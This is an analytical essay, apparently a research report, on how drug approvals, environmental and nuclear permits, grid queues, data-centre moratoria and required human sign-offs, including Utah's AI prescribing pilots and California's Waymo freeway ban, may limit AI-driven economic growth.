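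Critics objected almost immediately. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) lists complaints that the selection was opaque and that the programme had no legal basis. Some suspected that political appointees were doing reviews and that companies received vouchers for agreeing to lower prices or invest in US factories. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the short timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups wanted the FDA to be more open about the pilot and explain how it would become permanent.

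Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November, *Reuters* reported that the agency had shelved the programme. One of its sources said the FDA still accepted applications but did not move them forward. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, disputes this, saying that the pilot is continuing and that the FDA is using feedback from a June public hearing to improve it. Either way, companies planning a drug today can't count on a two-month review.

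### Staff shortages and AI at the FDA

The FDA also has fewer people to do the work. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still rebuilding after layoffs and early retirements in 2025. The agency has had no permanent commissioner since Makary left, and President Trump's nominee, Heidi Overton, was still waiting for confirmation in November.

A shortage of reviewers could slow much more than the final 1.3 years, because companies consult the FDA about trial designs years before they apply for approval. A company that gets unclear advice may run the wrong trial.

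AI could provide some of that capacity. The FDA has an AI tool called Elsa that helps staff write and summarise reports, and in December 2025 it announced plans to use AI agents to support reviews before approval. The agency reported 148 percent more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how much time the tools save. The FDA's acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but its chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have left.

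### Early trials and the data AI lacks

The benefit of speeding up a trial also depends on the trial's purpose. Teslo distinguishes trials that confirm whether a drug works, mainly in Phase 3, from smaller early trials that teach researchers how a drug and a disease behave in people. AI systems for drug discovery have been trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which often react differently from people. Poor choice of targets is the main weakness behind the Phase 2 failures. To choose better targets, these systems need human data, most of which has to come from trials.

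Slow early trials therefore also delay later drugs that build on their results. Phases 1 and 2 take 5.9 years on average, so researchers who need the results of one round of trials before designing the next can complete only two rounds in 15 years. If each round took two years, they could complete seven.

Early trials are probably also the easiest place for regulators to save time. In the United States, a company usually needs clearance from both an ethics committee and the FDA before a Phase 1 trial. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. The company then notifies the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, although this estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

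In July 2026, HHS announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up early drug research. It involves the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies, and aims to modernise regulations, make it easier for patients to take part in trials and improve the use of data. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* that US trials face growing competition from China and Australia and are losing ground to China. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that uses AI to plan trials, welcomed the plan but said that many companies design their trials badly, which faster reviews won't fix.

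If early trials move to countries with quicker procedures, researchers will get human data sooner even if US rules stay the same. The benefits could still take longer to reach American patients, because the FDA may ask for more evidence from patients in the United States before it approves a drug.

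## How much do permits slow the building of power plants, data centres and housing?

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado goes through the economy sector by sector and asks what better software could do for each. In large cities, land-use rules, which are set through local politics, are the biggest cause of high housing costs. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline or power line faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Computers and the internet did little about these problems, and he sees no reason to expect more from AI. He thinks transport and health have similar obstacles, such as the slow approval of drugs. He does expect AI to transform media, which needs no environmental permits, but media is perhaps 2 percent of world GDP.

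Dourado's four sectors are much larger. In the United States, health spending is about 18 percent of GDP. Housing is about 16 percent, counting rents, the estimated rental value of owner-occupied homes, and home building. Transport companies contribute 3 or 4 percent, and utilities and oil and gas producers about 3 percent. The total is roughly 40 percent. If these sectors stood still while the other 60 percent grew by 10 percent a year, GDP would grow by 6 percent in the first year, and then more slowly as spending shifted towards the slow sectors. So unless similar obstacles hold back most other sectors too, Dourado goes too far when he writes that stagnation will continue however good AI models get.

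Reform would also take a long time to work in housing. About three quarters of housing's share of GDP is the rental value of existing homes, and builders increase the number of homes by only about 1 percent a year. If cities allowed twice as many new homes, the extra homes would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth, plus a one-off rise in construction. Approval can be slow. California's housing department found in 2023 that San Francisco took an average of 523 days to approve a housing project and another 605 days to issue building permits. But in many places zoning forbids blocks of flats, so using AI to speed up approvals would not get them built.

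Regulation may explain less of the stagnation than Dourado thinks. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who found that federal regulation alone cannot explain why American business has become less dynamic. This is only weak evidence about housing, though, because most housing rules are local.

### Environmental reviews and lawsuits

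The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. Clean Air Task Force (2026) describes three levels of review. The lightest takes days or weeks. The middle level, an environmental assessment, must by law be finished within one year. Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement, which the agency must finish within two years, or three for extraordinarily complex cases. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that about 99 percent of reviews do not involve an impact statement.

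The median time agencies take to write a full environmental impact statement also fell, from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, but many recent reviews began before then, so the Council on Environmental Quality considers it too early to measure the limit's effect. The council's figures also include pauses, some of which developers caused.

Federal review matters less for wind and solar power than Dourado's description suggests. The full process took about 27 months for solar projects and 45 for wind in the sample described in Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. But *How Long Does It Take?* finds that solar and wind projects that went through federal review under NEPA account for only a small fraction of the large-scale renewable capacity that started up between 2010 and 2023. The Center for Progressive Reform,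 an advocacy group that defends regulation, argues more generally that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

Lawsuits can add to the wait after a review ends. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* examines 355 projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued before construction over 28 percent of the projects that needed a full statement, and over nearly two thirds of the solar projects. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 court cases, the median project spent 1 year and 7 months in legal proceedings. If 28 percent of projects lose that much time, the average loss across all projects with a full statement is about five months, much less than the review itself takes.

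That average leaves out the effect of the threat of a lawsuit. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) points out that this threat may change other projects, for better or worse. An agency that fears losing in court may also write a longer study.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such defeats less likely in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had rejected the railway's environmental statement, partly because it did not fully study the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not study the effects of such separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies on how detailed a statement must be. The ruling should allow shorter statements and discourage some lawsuits, but opponents can still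 sue. The litigation figures above mostly describe the years before the ruling.

### Queues for the electricity grid

A new power plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether the plant would overload existing lines and which upgrades its developer must pay for, and then the operator and developer sign an agreement. The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years, according to figures that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in July 2026 and the American Public Power Association summarises. Projects took more than five years from the first request to the start of operation, so roughly two of those years went on financing, equipment and construction. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the connection queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

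The queue makes the problem look bigger than it is, because developers often apply for projects they may never build. At the end of 2025, 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of power plants and storage were waiting. Only 13 percent of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020 was operating by then, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Even among projects with a signed agreement, developers withdraw more than 40 percent.

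A connection agreement alone doesn't get a gas plant running. The queues contain 253 GW of gas capacity, and about 18 percent of it, or 46 GW, has a signed or draft agreement. Yet developers planned to add only 6.3 GW in 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Some of the other plants are still under construction or waiting for turbines, whose makers have long order backlogs.

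In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission changed the connection rules so that grid operators study projects in groups and favour those that are ready to build, instead of taking every application in order. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, counts 460 GW that seven grid operators dropped from their queues between 2023 and 2026. By the end of June 2026 the national queue had shrunk to 1,919 GW and waiting times had begun to fall, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Four of the large grid operators also signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, which is better evidence of progress because a shorter queue does not by itself produce any electricity.

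The formula for building delays in the section on explosive growth gives a rough estimate of how much removing a three-year queue could raise growth. Suppose every investment took five years and reform reduced this to two. In an economy that would grow by 5 percent a year without any delay, growth would rise from 4.1 to 4.6 percent. In one that would grow by 30 percent without delay, it would rise from 16 to 21 percent. The true effect would be smaller, since most investments don't need a new grid connection.

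### Nuclear licences

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He also gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules. In March 2026 NRC officials expected to meet the 23 November deadline for the rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules, according to its *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026). A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) scheduled two major rules, on environmental review and radiation protection, for February 2027.

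The NRC has been more successful with individual permits. It reviewed a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee in 14 months, four months less than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). It also kept to an 18-month schedule for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project* reports that the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia waited almost 48 months for their licence, which they received in 2012. But that licence covered both construction and operation, while the new plants still need a separate operating licence.

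It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the 2025 order. The NRC approved TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 22 months after accepting the application, five months ahead of the original schedule. But that review was already half finished when Trump signed the order. The head of X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, credits both the agency's efficient work and reforms by Congress over the past six years.

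Faster permits haven't yet led to much faster construction. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott and, if it does, expects the plant to start up early next decade. The owner of Clinch River has announced no construction date and is still negotiating who will share the cost. TerraPower broke ground on its plant in April 2026, the month after it received its permit, according to the Department of Energy. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* notes that it had begun the non-nuclear parts in June 2024, during the permit review. However, Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) gives a completion date of 2030, three years later than the government's original target.

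Regulators and the industry disagree about what delayed the Vogtle reactors. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded in the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* that regulation did not unnecessarily delay construction. For the industry, Nichol (2022) lists in *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* an 11-month delay in approving the design, an 8-month delay in the licence and 215 later licensing actions. The two delays add up to 19 months at most, but each reactor started about seven years late. Unless the later licensing actions added several years, most of the delay had other causes.

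| Procedure | Official review | Lawsuits | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 2.2 years (median in 2024) | 1.6 years for the median project in court | Depends on the project |
| Grid connection | More than 3 years | No figure | About 2 years |
| Reactor construction permit | 14 to 22 months for the permits of 2026 | No figure | About 4 years of building planned at Kemmerer |

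### China's reactors and power plants

China builds power plants much faster than the United States does. In 2024 China added about 430 GW of generating capacity and the United States added about 50 GW, although China produces only a little more than twice as much electricity. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants.

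Reactors allow a closer comparison because both countries have built the AP1000, the model used at Vogtle. China's first, at Sanmen, took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, and Vogtle's first took just over ten. China then kept building, and its second series has reached construction milestones in 48 percent less time on average. Since China's first attempt was almost as slow as the American one, much of its present lead probably comes from practice, trained crews and steady orders. Quicker permits would help American companies gain that experience only if customers also ordered many reactors of the same design.

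### AI in permit work

Many grid operators now use automation and AI to speed up their connection studies, according to the Berkeley Lab figures. In 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, began working with Google on such tools, and Idaho National Laboratory said it would use Microsoft's AI to help write documents for nuclear permits. There is little published evidence on how much time these tools save.

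The permit review for the Clinch River reactor suggests how much time AI could save. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began the review in July 2025, and its staff finished the safety evaluation in June 2026. The agency held a public hearing in August and issued the permit in September. If AI had done all the technical work instantly, the review would have taken about three months instead of 14. But the owner has set no date for construction, so the reactor might not start any sooner.

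After publishing a final environmental statement, agencies took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision, although the minimum wait under federal rules was 30 days. Using AI to write the documents faster would not shorten that wait. Opponents can also use AI to write more objections and lawsuits, which could lengthen other stages because agencies have to answer them.

### Local opposition to data centres

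Permits affect AI itself most directly through data centres, which house its computers. A shortage of data centres would limit the computing power available for AI research. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. New York introduced the first statewide pause in July. It can last up to a year and applies to sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026).

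Voters have mostly supported restrictions on data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November 2026 favoured tighter controls. Edmond, Oklahoma, then extended its pause until the end of June 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a tied council vote, but a 135-day pause passed by 7 votes to 5.

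These votes overstate the effect on national construction. Places that hold a vote on data centres are probably more hostile to them than average, and a developer that one city turns away can try another. Boise, Idaho, banned very large data centres in November although it had no applications for any. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a wider trend of governments restricting data centres before anyone proposes one. National construction would slow much more if the few regions with plenty of land and power also refused data centres.

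Data centres connect to the grid as customers, so they don't join the queue for power plants. But they need electricity from new plants, and often new power lines. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 after 122 days of work and ran it partly on portable gas turbines. The county granted an air-pollution permit for 15 turbines about a year later. Other companies pay for new power plants, which takes longer. Google has an agreement with the reactor company Kairos Power, which broke ground on the first plant under that deal in April 2026.

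A company with its own gas plant still needs turbines, fuel and local permission to build. Edmond's pause covers rezoning and building permits, so a data centre with its own power supply would still have to wait.

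## Where must a person still check or approve what AI does?

Unlike permits, which come before work starts, many approvals come after it is done. A doctor signs a prescription, a lawyer signs a court filing, and a senior programmer approves a colleague's code before it goes live. AI can now draft all of these in minutes, so the speed of the whole job depends on whether a person still has to read and approve the draft.

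Sign-offs exist to catch errors, to fix who is liable if something goes wrong, and to reassure whoever receives the work. Better AI mainly reduces the need to catch errors. As a rough rule, checking pays for itself if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *e* is the share of AI outputs that contain an error, *c* is the share of errors a reviewer catches, *L* is the damage an uncaught error does, and *r* is the cost of one review. Suppose a review costs $20, the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, and each error would do $5,000 of damage. If AI makes an error in 1 percent of cases, a review prevents $40 of damage on average and is worth doing. If AI improves to 0.1 percent, a review prevents only $4 of damage and is a waste of money. But if an error costs $50,000, checking is still worthwhile even at the lower error rate.

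Liability doesn't disappear when errors become rare. Fewer claims make insurance cheaper, but someone must still hold the policy and answer to the injured person. An AI company could take over that role from the doctor or lawyer, which would require new contracts or laws rather than a better model. Reassurance depends on what the patient or client believes. Patients can't observe an AI system's error rate, so a better system will earn their trust only once it has a record they can see.

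### Laws that require a human decision

In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to prescribe drugs, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. An insurer could therefore automate approvals and keep people for refusals.

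Courts have begun to write their own rules for checking AI's work. One federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites this rule in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026).

Public agencies in the European Union face a broader restriction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, although national laws can make exceptions. Germany, for example, allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a statute permits it and the decision requires no discretion or judgement from an official, as when a formula determines a fee.

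Rules like these can take up very different amounts of time. The Texas judge's rule requires a lawyer to redo much of the research. The prescribing laws require a licensed person to decide but don't set a minimum time for the decision. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each request could sign 360 an hour but would catch few errors.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether a state can relax the prescribing rule in stages. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily adjust existing rules for a single AI product. To do this, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

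Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its first prescribing agreement in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The agreement runs for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). During that time, the state makes exceptions to its laws on professional licences, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

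In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app accepts only patients with mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

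Both companies must start with full human review and earn their way out of it:

| Stage | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A doctor approves every renewal |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The AI renews, and a doctor reviews every case soon afterwards |
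| 3 | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect and every escalated case | Doctors review a random sample of about 10 percent |

Nolla's AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the doctors in 95 percent of cases, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves the move in writing. Routine human review falls twentyfold across the stages, from two reviews per prescription to one for every ten.

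A clean record over a few hundred patients rules out only fairly common harms. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170 (at 95 percent confidence). That is probably good enough for an acne cream. For a drug where a wrong prescription might kill someone, a regulator may want to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 patients without a case. Trust based on a track record therefore builds most slowly where mistakes are rare and serious.

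These checks also take time. Nolla's first two stages last at least four weeks and eight weeks, so sampling can't begin before the end of December 2026. Doctronic has taken longer. It had to get through 250 renewals in each class of drugs under a doctor's review, according to Dinsmore. In July, six months after the launch, doctors were still checking every order.

The early safety results are good but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious incidents. In cases where the chatbot and the doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. However, an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

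In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. They also objected that the state had not told them about the system until it was live. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also argued that renewals need individual judgement.

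The state refused. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every case and that the chatbot must ask about side effects, allergies and other drugs each time. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human doctor at any stage, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

The critics have a stronger case when the AI lacks information. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while the chatbot can't. A doctor on a video call can't either, so this is an argument for taking a measurement rather than for requiring a doctor's signature.

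The approach is spreading. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that by October Utah had four such pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services. The federal position is less clear. The FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* mentions a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, that would let AI prescribe only where a state authorises it.

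### California's order against Waymo

Regulators can also take permission back. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from carrying passengers on freeways without a driver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco area. Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

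Waymo's overall safety record is very good. A study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's own figures are even better. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over some 271 million miles, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000.

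The DMV could accept all of these numbers and still issue its order. Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in November 2025, so its record there is short. Closed lanes and police stops are also a small part of driving, so a car could handle them badly without much effect on its average. The DMV was particularly concerned that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Because the cars share software, a fault can recur in every one of them and endanger more people than a single bad driver would.

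California's order restricts Waymo only on freeways, not on city streets, and the company can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order doesn't apply. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts this as the second halt of the year.

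A business that had relied on driverless freeway trips would have needed human drivers immediately. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some people available even when AI does the job better on average, and paying them uses up part of the savings.

### The time it takes to check AI's work

Most sign-offs inside companies come from company policy rather than law. Frey argues in Social Europe that checking will keep AI's effect on productivity below that of the personal computer and the internet. A spreadsheet can spread a wrong input, but it does the sums correctly. AI writes plausible text and code that may be wrong, so someone with relevant expertise has to check it. Frey calls this a "verification tax". The net time saved is the time AI saves on drafting minus the time people spend checking the draft.

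Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm that filed an emergency motion with invented citations. The opposing lawyers found the errors, which the firm's own review had missed. Frey also cites the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that once AI makes doing the work almost free, the constraint becomes people's limited capacity to check results and take responsibility for them.

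AI's effect on productivity should vary with how easy the work is to check, and the studies Frey cites fit this. In a large field study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. New staff gained much more, and the most experienced gained little. The questions were standardised, so staff could quickly see whether a suggested answer was right.

METR found the opposite in a 2025 trial with software developers. It gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, and spent much of their time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the code. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

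That trial used tools from early 2025, and its result is probably out of date. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with newer AI tools than without AI, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could have been zero. METR also distrusted the estimate because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

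Neither trial measured the effect on colleagues who review the code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines this by comparing open-source projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Total output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and produced 19 percent less of their own. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes in the projects may explain part of the drop.

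When AI speeds up writing code more than reviewing it, review can take up most of a team's time. Suppose a change to a program takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and AI makes the writing five times faster. Each change then takes 1.8 hours instead of 5, so the team completes 2.8 times as many, and review grows from 20 percent of its time to 56 percent. If AI-written code takes twice as long to review, the team completes only 1.8 times as many changes as before. Letting AI review half the changes by itself would raise that number, so the limit depends heavily on the team's review policy.

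Frey warns that companies may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts if they let AI write first drafts. Those juniors would have become the people who check AI's work ten years later, so checkers could become scarcer over time.

His prediction about the whole economy is less well supported. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that labour productivity grew 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, after adjusting for how intensively people and machines were used. A single year of data can't show much, and we can't tell from it whether checking was the cause.

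### Company surveys on adoption and profit

Surveys show that companies have adopted AI faster than they have changed how they work. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. But outside the high performers (6 percent of the sample), only about a quarter had redesigned their work around AI. The others had added it to existing processes, which usually leaves the old approvals in place.

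Profits from AI are modest so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. In November, economists told the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh that the use of AI was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

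These findings fit Frey's argument, but there are other possible explanations. Competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI would raise output without raising profits. Some companies may not have reorganised yet. McKinsey does point to a problem with approvals, which better models won't solve. Companies often split responsibility for AI between several departments, and then nobody can say which of its decisions need a person's approval or who is accountable when it fails.

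### Work that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking has not held AI back in the same way. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof's 17 million lines. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

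They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. It doesn't matter who wrote the steps or how many there are. People still have to check that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Both checks are quick compared with reading the proof.

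Other work can be checked by computer to the extent that someone can write down exactly what counts as a correct result:

| Work | What a computer can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether the program meets a written specification | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| Delivery routes and timetables | Whether the plan breaks a rule, and what it costs | Which rules and costs matter |
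| Court filings | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the cases support the argument |
| Prescriptions | Whether a drug clashes with recorded allergies or other drugs | Whether the record is complete and the patient has changed |

This kind of check would have caught Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations, but not a real case that the lawyers had misread.

Software is probably the largest opportunity for automated checking. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but rarely did so outside areas such as aircraft controls and security because the proofs took so much expert labour. AI that can write millions of lines of proof removes much of that labour. Writing the specification is still hard, and the proof won't catch an error in it. Nobody could write a specification for much office work, such as a marketing plan or a reference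 for a former employee.

### Services in which people want a person

Some people want a human doctor, teacher or carer even if AI does the job equally well. The evidence suggests this preference is strong for emotional support and weaker elsewhere.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who read sympathetic replies to their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some of them as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and they tended to choose a human when they wanted emotional contact. Because the label alone created the gap in ratings, better writing can't close it.

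Job interviews gave a different result. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report on an experiment with about 70,000 job applicants, in which people still made the hiring decisions. Of the applicants who could choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent, 78 percent chose the AI. This may be because applicants care more about getting the job than about talking to a recruiter.

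Taxi passengers seem similar. Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Fortune*, in cities where people could usually have called a human driver instead.

None of this evidence follows the same people for years, so it can't show whether the preference lasts. Familiarity may weaken it, as it probably has for driverless cars, while a few well-known failures could strengthen it. Prices will also matter, since Nolla charges $4.99 a month and Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, far less than a doctor's visit usually costs. If the Baumol effect raises the price of human services further, some people who say they want a person will settle for AI, while others will have become rich enough to keep paying for a person.

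## Would slow procedures survive if removing them paid enough?

The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that people choose their rules and can change them. A legislature can change how long an agency may spend on a permit, unlike how long a bone takes to heal. If AI makes much faster growth possible, a country that keeps a slow rule gives up more income than before and grows more slowly than countries that don't.

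Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. If one grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the second is 10 percent larger after ten years, a gap that voters may hardly notice. If slow procedures hold the first to 3 percent while the second grows by 10 percent, the second is 93 percent larger after ten years. It could then spend almost twice as much on its armed forces for the same share of output.

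Higher stakes also give some people more reason to defend a rule. When AI makes other work cheap, whoever controls a required step can charge more for it, and so has more to lose from reform and more money to lobby against it. Reformers may also gain little from partial success. If a project needs four consecutive one-year approvals, abolishing one still leaves a three-year wait.

### What it would take for regulation to prevent explosive growth

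In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, but accept that it may cause delays. To block such growth, governments would have to restrict AI for several decades, in almost every country that could use it, and keep catching people who broke the rules.

A few countries that stayed outside such an agreement could defeat it. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output grew by 50 percent a year and all others by 3 percent. World output would grow by 15 percent in the first year and by more than 30 percent in the fifth, which meets the usual definition of explosive growth.

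Enforcement would also get harder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 9 to 16 months. If that continued and hardware prices kept falling as they have, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $6,000 and $350,000 in ten years. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, but they would struggle to find every small one that could then do the same training.

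Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy. Countries have strong military reasons to want the weapons, and arms control has only partly limited their spread. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a large and visible AI failure could scare governments into acting together.

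Their argument is more convincing for limits on AI itself than for procedures in other sectors. Someone might train a model in secret, but nobody can secretly build a power station, and pharmacies won't stock an unapproved drug. The English bans were also meant to hold back foreigners. The bans' failure suggests that one government can't stop others from growing, but it is weak evidence about whether governments remove slow rules at home.

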